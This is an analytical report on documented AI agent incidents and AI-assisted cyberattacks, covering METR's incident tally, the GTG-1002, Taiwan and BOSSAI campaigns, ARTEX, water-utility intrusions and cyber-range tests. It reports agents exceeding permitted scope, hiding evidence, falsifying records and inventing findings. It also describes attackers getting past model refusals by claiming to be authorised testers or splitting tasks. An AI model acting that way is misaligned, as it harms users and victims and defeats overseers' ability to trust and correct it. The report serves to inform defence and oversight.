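The best evidence from outside hacking tests is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), which listed 44 incidents by June. METR counted a case if an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, and left out tests that researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour. It scored each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope, and for deceptiveness, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection or hide the evidence.

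Of the 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR thinks most of the 24 public cases happened in real use. Irregular describes two cases that also arose in routine work. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server ran into a login barrier, found another way to get full control of the machine, and used it without asking. Another agent collected login tokens, one of which it knew belonged to a different user. Nobody had told either agent to hack anything, so this behaviour can occur without a misconfigured hacking test.

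METR's list of 44 incidents includes agents that cheated on a test as well as break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, so it is easy to exaggerate the damage by citing only the total. Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled a user who looked closely.

METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. That finding may already be out of date, because a month later some of OpenAI's test agents falsified parts of their own records, though only in small trials.

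The 44 cases are also far from a random sample. METR found more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Google and Meta also took part in the assessment behind the list, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but none of the cases came from their public documents. That absence doesn't show that their agents behave better, because companies that publish more about their failures look worse in a count like this one.

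METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the severity of each incident. The same model was responsible for seven of them.

### Incidents that nobody reports

METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Anthropic's experience suggests that companies could quite realistically miss incidents. It found its first three only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and its first search missed the fourth. A company that says it knows of no incidents may never have searched for them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, with Claude reading the 9.2 million that an initial scan had marked as suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

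Disclosures also come in clusters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI. It is fairly likely that the sudden rise in announcements in July and August 2026 was partly due to more searching for such incidents, since at least one had happened months earlier.

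*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, health care and industry have formal systems for reporting accidents and near-misses. It appeared a year before these disclosures, when there were far fewer incidents to analyse. METR has since called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These measures would help explain individual cases, but calculating how often such incidents occur also requires the total number of runs, which nobody outside the companies knows.

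Suppose a company checked a random sample of n ordinary runs for unauthorised actions and found none. It could then be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3/n. It would need three thousand clean runs to put the rate below 1 in 1,000, and three million to put it below 1 in a million. Even that rate might be too high. If customers started ten million runs a day, it would produce ten unauthorised actions daily, most of them probably trivial.

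Anthropic's search shows that a model can read records on this scale. But the company was looking for serious attacks over the internet, mostly in tests and training, not for every overstepped permission in customers' work. The model reading the records may also accept another model's excuses, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5, so people would have to check a sample of the runs it had marked as clean.

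## Hacking campaigns run with groups of AI agents

Most of the harm described so far began with an agent going wrong, but people can also misuse agents that do what their user wants. In three campaigns that came to light between November 2025 and November 2026, people used groups of agents to break into governments, companies and universities. The attackers stole data in all three, but there are no reports that they interrupted a service. Some news reports called one campaign fully autonomous, although a person probably played a larger part than that suggests.

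### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to GTG-1002, its name for a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them.

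People chose the targets. Once an operator had entered a target, software the group had built used Claude to split the attack into small jobs, such as mapping a network or testing a stolen login, and gave each job to a subagent. Anthropic's own research feature uses a lead agent and subagents in much the same way. The agents worked on several targets at once and kept track of their progress in each attack over several days.

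The operators stepped in mainly to approve the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen logins to go deeper, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours, and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing their findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work.

That figure measures effort, and the operators still made most of the important decisions. It also shows how little time an attacker needs to spend supervising agents. Someone who spends ten minutes on every two hours of agent work could in principle direct twelve intrusions at once.

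The agents took login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data. At one technology company, they searched the databases and sorted what they found by its value to an intelligence service. The group then seems to have passed its access to other teams, so the spying may have continued after the agents finished.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down, and Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign ended after its sustained activity led to its detection. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

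Anthropic could see what the operators asked Claude to do, which is good evidence about how they divided the work, but not what they did without Claude. It also named no victims who could confirm the account. It has a commercial interest too, because Anthropic uses the report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence, which it sells. But a company gains little from announcing that spies used its product to enter government agencies, which makes the central claim more believable.

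### Four days in Taiwan's government systems

The operation against Taiwan was discovered because the attackers were careless. Dream, an Israeli security company, found an archive of 1,395 files online, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The files showed that someone had built an attack platform from OpenClaw and a similar free program called Hermes, neither of which was made for hacking.

Up to eight agents worked at the same time. Over four days in early July 2026, they mapped 21 government systems, got into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The platform ranked the possible ways in and updated the ranking as new information came in. When one attempt failed, it had another agent search the internet for an alternative. CPO Magazine reports that the agents got into all 85 accounts by trying only predictable passwords.

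The agents then turned to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) says the operation "moved into" these organisations, but Tom's Hardware says only that the attackers expanded their activity to them. The business magazine Inc. Russia points out that Dream gave no evidence that the agents got in. The energy companies are therefore best described as targets that the agents probed. Getting into an office computer at one of them would have completed only the first of the five stages between an intrusion and physical harm.

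Dream did not name the victim, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack a day after Dream published its findings, which makes this the best corroborated of the three campaigns. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the ministry said it had investigated the attack's sources, methods and extent, and that the affected offices had dealt with it. The ministry's investigation seems to have begun around 20 July, about two weeks after the agents finished.

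The attackers' identity is less certain. The operators wrote to one another in Simplified Chinese, which Dream considers a strong sign of a connection to China, but the company did not attribute the attack to any country, and the ministry's statement did not mention China. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* still says that China launched it. The article also describes the eight agents as eight open-source models, although Dream could not identify the model behind any of them.

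### One operator and twelve agents

The third campaign is the clearest example of a person directing agents centrally. On 4 November 2026, the security company Acronis (2026) described an operator who had used twelve agents against organisations in eleven countries. Acronis calls the system BOSSAI and believes the operator is Taiwanese. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the target list contained hundreds of organisations, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems.

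Some agents wrote code, others scanned websites, and others carried out the attacks. They did not interact with each other, although Acronis describes them as "working together". The operator coordinated their work, assigning tasks and checking progress through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE. Saved instructions carried methods and details about targets from one campaign to the next. The operator did not approve every action. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that several tools ran without approval, so the agents could choose and use them within the permissions they had.

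BOSSAI's agents depended on the operator to pass on anything useful, so the campaign could move only as fast as one person could manage. In the cluster that attacked Hugging Face, one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others within hours, and new coordinators could emerge. The separation between BOSSAI's agents also kept one agent's mistake from spreading unless the operator repeated it.

The most sensitive data came from Taipei's emergency services. The fire department's patient care system exposed heart readings, vital signs and ambulance video from 2018, and the agents also took case records from the dispatch system. In Mexico, the agents collected about 206,800 residential phone records. In Thailand, they identified 489 targets at 45 universities but took data from only three of the universities.

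Emergency dispatch is critical infrastructure, and people could die if it failed. But Acronis found stolen records and no delayed ambulances, and an intruder who can access old cases can't necessarily interfere with new calls. The number of organisations targeted is also a poor measure of the damage, because Acronis confirmed far fewer breaches.

Acronis found the campaign through a badly configured server that held more than 90,000 files, including chat histories, logs and victims' data. Such records show an attacker's methods in unusual detail. However, these files and Dream's archive come only from attackers careless enough to leave them exposed, so more skilled groups may be using agents better than these cases suggest. Agents also wrote some of the records in both collections, and the GTG-1002 case shows that agents can invent successes. The findings are most reliable where stolen data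 or a victim's own investigation supports them.

Acronis concludes that one person can now run an operation that used to need a team. That is plausible given the number of targets, but no one has compared the results with what a team would have achieved. Acronis sells security products to firms that manage other companies' computers. In the press release for its wider threat report, it warns these firms that a single compromised account could put many of their clients at risk. This commercial interest is a reason to give the files more weight than Acronis's conclusions from them, though it doesn't make the findings false.

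### Were any of these attacks fully autonomous?

SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that Taiwanese officials described the Taiwan operation as a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that many security professionals stopped short of calling it fully autonomous. Even so, the phrase "fully autonomous" has been applied mainly to this operation, and SecureWorld's title is typical.

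Two experts at Russian security companies gave Inc. Russia more precise objections. Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky said the published evidence shows a high degree of automation but does not show that people were absent at every stage. He said someone probably chose the target, prepared the tools and wrote the task. Denis Kuvshinov of Positive Technologies proposed testing instead whether a person made decisions after the system started, such as which weakness to use or which server to enter next.

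Kuvshinov's test seems more useful to me, because what matters to defenders is whether an attack would continue without its operator. A person starts every agent, so if an attack couldn't count as autonomous when a person had chosen its task, hardly any would. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a test that people at OpenAI had set.

| Attack | Who chose the target | Who chose the way in | A person's part during the attack |
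|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Agents | Approved break-ins, use of stolen logins and data to take |
| Taiwan | Probably a person | Largely agents | Unclear, though officials describe a hybrid |
| BOSSAI | The operator | Agents, within assigned tasks | Assigned tasks and coordinated the agents |
| Hugging Face | Agents | Agents | None |

GTG-1002 clearly fails the test, and so does BOSSAI, although its agents made some choices alone. The Taiwan case remains open. Dream's archive shows agents choosing their own routes, but the agents' files may not record what a person did alongside them. It is also unclear whether the agents or their operator decided to target the energy companies. If the agents did, the operation was more autonomous than the choice of the first target suggests.

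Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied another case, in which an attacker directed an agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent found targets and started attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work.

In December 2025 Axios wrote that fully autonomous attacks "remain out of reach", because attackers still needed special tools, human operators or ways around a model's safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents can break into a real company with nobody directing them, at least when their developer has switched off the filters. People may therefore stay involved partly by choice. A spy cares which secrets the agents take and how much they risk discovery, and a few minutes of review is little effort for control over both.

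The GTG-1002 campaign complicates the argument for restricting unsupervised agents. Its operators approved every major step, so it would have complied with a rule requiring human approval. Such a rule does not protect against attackers who supervise their own agents.

### The FBI and CISA warnings

By November 2026 attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. On 13 November the FBI issued a warning about ARTEX, a program that uses a group of agents to break into computer systems. A developer using the name "Autumn-27" had released it free in July for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets testers attack its systems to find weaknesses. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the user gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and the program divides the work among specialised agents. The user can watch on a dashboard and intervene.

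The FBI said various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including energy and health care. It said some intrusions went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*), where privileged access means the kind of control an administrator has. The FBI also warned that people with little technical knowledge could use ARTEX to attack several targets at once. Attackers had used it to steal personal information about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

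In another case, attackers compromised a backup service from the software company ConnectWise and then targeted its customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. But the FBI statement in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) refers to "attempted authentication", meaning that the attackers tried to log in. Some attempts may have worked, but 2,250 is not a count of successful break-ins.

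The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks, but others still distribute copies. The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, 1,608 of them still open to the public internet. These figures do not measure the number of attacks, because legitimate testers also use the program and one installation can attack many targets. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives a better idea of the scale. It cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

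CISA's alert of 30 November covered ARTEX and several similar programs. CISA judged that these programs add speed and scale but "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers or the weaknesses they target, as quoted by MeriTalk. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reached a similar view six days earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that such programs mostly look for easy openings, such as leaked or factory-set passwords and badly configured systems. The Taiwan operation fits this description, since Dream's published findings do not show the agents successfully using any previously unknown flaw.

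The absence of new methods is only partly reassuring, because agents can try existing ones on many more targets. A small utility can therefore no longer count on being too obscure to attract attention. Suppose that one water company in 200 still has a factory-set password on a system that outsiders can reach. An attacker with time to check 20 companies by hand has about a 10% chance of finding at least one such password (1 − 0.995²⁰). Agents that check 1,000 companies in the same way have a chance of more than 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). The one-in-200 figure is invented, and a password alone would not necessarily let anyone stop the pumps.

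Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems similarly argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. He says agents are now cheap enough for attackers to examine a minor organisation's forgotten websites and old software closely. He also doubts that faster detection will be enough, because an alert may arrive within seconds but the decision to take a working system offline "can still take an hour".

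When an intrusion takes less than three hours, an hour's delay in responding gives the attackers over a third of the time they need. CISA therefore advises organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to contain an attack. At a waterworks, that person would also need to know whether the plant can run safely with the affected computers disconnected.

The agents' speed also makes them easier to notice. ARTEX produces a lot of traffic, and CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity. The NCSC suggests placing decoys where no legitimate user would go, which could reveal the agents and waste their time.

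Most of the agencies' other advice is familiar, such as connecting fewer systems to the internet, using stronger login checks, separating networks and fixing serious flaws promptly. Installing a fix without testing it has its own risks. Security companies tend to recommend more than this, and John Harmon, a vice president at Elastic, told MeriTalk that attackers are automating, "so cyber defenders must too". He may be right, and the NCSC also expects agents to become the best defence in time. But Elastic would profit if operators followed his advice, and the agencies say the basics should come first for now.

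### Refusals and open models

All these attackers needed a language model that would comply with their requests. The BOSSAI case is the best evidence that refusals can hinder them. According to Cybernews, commercial models helped the operator build infrastructure but repeatedly refused to take part in the attacks. Chinese commercial models also refused and responded with lectures about cyber law. The operator then switched to less capable models on computers he controlled. These models were short of computing power, and the agents made many mistakes.

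Other attackers got past the refusals by lying. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. The attackers in Taiwan likewise presented their intrusion as an authorised test. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX most often chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they were cheap and partly for their "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

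This lie is hard for a model to detect because real testers make the same requests. Refusing all of them would also hinder defenders, as when commercial models blocked an investigation by Hugging Face's staff. Much of the harm also requires little that looks like expert hacking. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described an attacker with limited skills who used several commercial AI services to break into network firewalls on a large scale. The attacker exploited weak passwords and exposed login pages, not flaws in the firewalls.

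A company that runs a model for its customers can refuse individual requests, but it can also look for suspicious patterns across an account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, and then close the account. Attackers may respond by using other people's accounts. Amazon reported a campaign in which ARTEX agents stole the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI models, and the stolen keys were then used to pay for the computing needed to find more. Closing one account may therefore not stop a campaign, though this one was still a long way from agents operating with no person behind them.

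An attacker who runs a downloaded model has no account for a provider to close, and can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. The remaining limits are the model's ability and the cost of the computers needed to run it. Both were obstacles for BOSSAI's operator, but they will weaken as better models become free to download and cheaper to run.

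## Attacks on industrial controls, real and simulated

There is no evidence that the groups of agents in the espionage and other hacking campaigns reached operational technology (OT). In early 2026, however, an AI model pointed an attacker towards the OT of a Mexican water utility, though the attempt failed. In July, attackers interfered with the controls of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, where a treatment plant stopped, but AI's role is unproven. Models have done more in laboratory tests than in any known attack on industrial controls, though under easier conditions than a real attacker would face.

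### A water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit Security later recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) counts nine government bodies among the victims, while Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* counts ten and a financial institution. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, to help investigate that intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them AI-written attack programs.

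The attacker directed Claude through conversation, sending more than 1,000 prompts during the campaign. According to SC Media, the attacker pretended to be hunting for bugs. Claude objected to requests to delete logs, but the attacker overcame its objections by claiming to do authorised security research.

Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, while the GPT models analysed stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude's main program for use inside the hacked networks was 17,000 lines long, and Claude named it "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". The program used techniques that were already public, and Claude's contribution was speed. For example, Claude took another tool, for controlling hacked computers remotely, from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

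In January 2026 the attacker got into the utility's office network and had Claude survey it. One server collected data from industrial equipment and let staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems and had told Claude nothing about them, but Claude recognised the server as a link to the utility's OT and rated it an important target. Dragos writes that this took hours and would usually take an attacker working by hand considerably longer.

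The attempt to enter OT failed at the server's login page, which asked for a single password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, which Help Net Security attributes to the utility's decent password habits. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further, so the intrusion ended at the third of the five stages between entry and physical harm. Dragos also reports no interruption to the water supply. SOCRadar reports that the attacker took records from the utility, including about 3,500 on procurement and 5,000 on suppliers' bids.

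AI's role in this case is well documented. The investigators have the programs Claude wrote, and OpenAI confirmed to Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse material from the hacked systems (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). It is less clear who decided to target the OT. Dragos emphasises that Claude picked out and analysed the server independently, whereas Help Net Security writes that the attacker instructed Claude to attack it. Both accounts can be right if Claude suggested the target and the attacker approved it. In that case, a person made the most important decision, and the attack is poor evidence about unsupervised agents.

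Dragos, which sells tools for detecting intruders inside OT, concludes that prevention alone will become less effective and that utilities also need such tools. Prevention worked in Monterrey, where Claude could not guess a password. Dragos may still be right about the future, since a good password is no help once an intruder finds it written in a file. The company also avoids some of the alarm that would suit its business, writing that its investigations have not found attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. By contrast, Rahul Powar, the head of another security company, Red Sift, claims in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* that AI tools lower the barrier to entry "almost to zero", which is hard to reconcile with the Monterrey attack's failure at a login page.

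### AI-written programs for attacking controllers

On 19 August 2026 five American agencies (the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency) warned that attackers were using AI to write programs to attack Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of industrial controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes programs that look like ordinary monitoring software and can read and change data in a controller. The attackers look for controllers that are open to the internet or poorly protected. Their main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

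The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring these sites and preparing to disrupt them later. They reported no loss of service and gave no count of victims. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* is much more dramatic than these accounts, claiming in its title that the malware is already hitting infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale".

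The agencies state as fact that AI generated the programs, but they do not explain how they know. The claim is credible, since they may have evidence they cannot publish, but outsiders cannot check it. It also covers only who or what wrote the code. A person could have asked a chatbot for the programs and run them by hand, and the agencies do not describe agents that choose targets or act alone.

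The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that such programs require. But Help Net Security points out that sending an instruction to an industrial controller has been easy for years. Knowing which instruction would do damage is harder, so the reduction matters less than it might seem.

### The Minnesota water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers struck the operational technology (OT) of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In the small city of Braham, an operator found on the morning of 27 July that the treatment plant's pump was not working, according to McLaughlin (2026) in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Other places had less trouble, according to The Hacker News (2026). Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several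 wastewater pumping stations, and its staff ran the system by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services going after the attack affected automated controls, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency.

State officials told Fortune (2026) that the 30 "impacted" systems were those where investigators had confirmed malicious activity in the system's technology, whether or not anyone's water supply suffered. Of the four cities that described their problems publicly, only Braham had a plant go offline. There were no reports that the attack affected drinking water quality, according to eSecurity Planet's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*.

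Several officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that American intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was probably responsible for the cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities (*U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, 2026). The federal government had not officially confirmed this by 4 August, when the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center published *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

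No public evidence shows that AI played a part in the attacks on American water systems. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) comes closest to suggesting a connection by noting that the AI-generated programs in the August warning target a kind of device that had a key role in those attacks. But two groups can attack the same device with different programs. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes the wider series of attacks, which caused flooding and loss of water pressure in at least seven states and stopped a British gas-fired power plant for four days. As of October, nobody had publicly attributed any of them to AI.

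The Minnesota attackers may not have needed AI. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that on 22 July, four days before the Minnesota attacks, the FBI, EPA and CISA repeated an earlier warning that attackers linked to Iran were interfering with industrial controllers. In attacks of this kind since March, the intruders had simply connected to controllers that were open to the internet. Minnesota is therefore a useful baseline for judging AI. If agents one day attack 30 water systems in two days, the number alone will not show that they can do anything people could not already do.

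### What the Frenos study measured

The security company Frenos tested whether six leading commercial models and four that anyone can download could plan attacks on industrial systems such as power grids and water plants. News outlets reported the results in October 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down the 16,980 tests into 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 runs in a simulator. Success rates for complete plans varied greatly.

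| Models | Attempts that produced a workable plan |
|---|---|
| Three best commercial models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other commercial models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign downloadable model | 36.2% |
| Best American downloadable model | 5.2% |

Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that Frenos gave each model a target, the attacker's existing access, the possible actions and a goal. The model had to order the actions to achieve the goal, and the researchers then checked whether the plan worked in simulation.

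A real attacker would have to obtain all of this first. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) says operators have considerably less time to prepare if AI can successfully design almost nine in ten attack plans. That is reasonable only if planning is what holds attackers back. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into a plant's network, a 30% chance of learning its layout and a 20% chance of carrying out a correct plan without mistakes. Raising the chance of a correct plan from 30% to 90% would triple the overall chance of success, but only from 0.18% to 0.54%. These figures are invented, and a skilled attacker would have better odds. In Monterrey, Claude had a plausible plan, but the attack failed because Claude could not get in.

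The models also made mistakes that could ruin an attack, such as leaving out necessary steps or assuming privileges the attacker did not have. An expert could correct such a plan, but a novice might not notice the error until it set off an alarm. So the plans would probably be most useful to people who already knew something about industrial systems.

Frenos distinguishes between the share of attack routes that a model worked out at least once and the share of all attempts that succeeded. A model that solves a route once in ten attempts gets full credit on the first measure and a tenth on the second. An attacker in a simulator can discard the nine bad plans without consequence, but at a real plant there may be no way to tell which plan works without trying it.

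Yeni Şafak attributes the gap between commercial and downloadable models to a difference in safeguards. I think a difference in ability is more likely, because commercial models scored highest even though they tend to refuse more. Key4biz notes that the study does not establish when the downloadable models will catch up.

Frenos has a commercial interest in finding that AI can plan attacks on OT. CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog* describes Frenos's product as a platform that simulates such attacks for companies that want to test their defences. Frenos also withheld the names of the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same ones. To its credit, the company stated the main limits itself, including that the models had not found or attacked any real plant.

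### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can both plan and carry out an attack. In one range, The Last Ones, the model attacks a company's office network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

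| Results published | Model | Office network, 32 steps | Industrial controls, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs | Not completed |
| May 2026 | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | Not reported |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the office network, and it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish the industrial range, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

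AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished both ranges a month later. This is the clearest evidence from AISI that a model can attack simulated industrial controls without a person directing each step, but it consists of only three successes on one small system. Anthropic and OpenAI have since produced stronger models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the May results probably understate what today's models can do. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

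### How reliable each step must be

A long attack is hard to complete because one failed step can end it. If a model completes each of n independent steps with probability p, it finishes the attack with probability pⁿ. To finish a share s of its runs, it needs p = s^(1/n).

| Result | Success needed at each step | Failures per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of runs over 32 steps | 96.3% | 37 |
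| 60% of runs over 32 steps | 98.4% | 16 |
| 30% of runs over 7 steps | 84.2% | 158 |

Doubling the share of completed runs from 30% to 60% therefore takes an improvement of only about two percentage points at each step. Models could go from rarely finishing a long attack to usually finishing it without a large advance in any single skill. Part of the apparent improvement between April and May may also be luck. Each version had only ten runs, and their 95% Wilson intervals overlap considerably (11% to 60% for the earlier version and 31% to 83% for the later one).

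Some steps were probably harder than others. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success and each run ended at its first failure, the average run would complete about 18 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, which suggests that it tended to fail at a few difficult steps fairly late in the attack. An organisation that knew which steps these were could defend against them first.

Retries make the attack much easier. If a model gets three independent tries at each step, it needs to succeed only two-thirds of the time on each try to have a 96.3% chance of success at that step, because 1 − (1/3)³ = 0.963. If the attacker can also repeat the whole attack, a 30% chance of success becomes a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰), but only if the attempts are independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail all ten times. More computing also helps. AISI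 capped each run at 100 million tokens and expects that a higher limit would have produced better results.

Live defenders would lower the success rate. If they had a 5% chance of catching and removing the intruder at each of 32 steps, a model that would otherwise finish 60% of its runs would finish only about 12% (0.6 × 0.95³²). Failed attempts and retries would also create more activity that the defenders might notice. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI is now building ranges with defences. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that tests probably need people who can detect and counter an attack, even though such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill.

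### A test on real controllers

The American consultancy Booz Allen tested models on physical equipment in its Virginia laboratory. It built an isolated network to represent a factory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Staff told the models only the network's boundaries. The models met all eight of Booz Allen's goals, and in the last test one of them found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's normal functions, as a skilled engineer could have done, but they worked faster. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to acting within the control system in just over 16 minutes.

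This is stronger evidence than a written plan, because the models had to discover the network themselves and deal with real equipment. Firewalls and other security tools slowed them down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a setting on the equipment blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely, but the models often found ways around such obstacles.

The eight successes show what the models could do but do not measure how often an attack would work. Booz Allen, which sells security services, chose both the goals and the network. The test required the models to pause for a person's approval before they caused any physical movement. A criminal would not have to follow this rule, but it means that no model moved anything unsupervised in the test.

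An operator who needs an hour to decide whether to disconnect the plant would be too late to stop a 16-minute intrusion. Booz Allen's result therefore supports automatic barriers, such as a controller that rejects certain commands while the plant is running.

### Why most breaches do not cause lasting damage

An attacker who controls a machine still has to know how to break it. Help Net Security illustrates this with two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration interfered with the cooling system in a way that destroyed its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. ZionSiphon, a program designed to sabotage Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a programming error, and its author hadn't finished the part meant to change the water treatment. Kaspersky researchers reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations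 from the same three months and wrote that many attempts to interfere with industrial systems looked "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

Help Net Security argues that AI is starting to supply the missing knowledge, because Claude explained the importance of the Monterrey server to an attacker who had not known it was there. I think this goes too far. Recognising the server that leads to the pumps takes general knowledge of industrial networks. Working out which change would wreck a particular pump requires knowing its design, its maintenance history and how the rest of the plant would react. Some of this is recorded only on paper or known only to staff.

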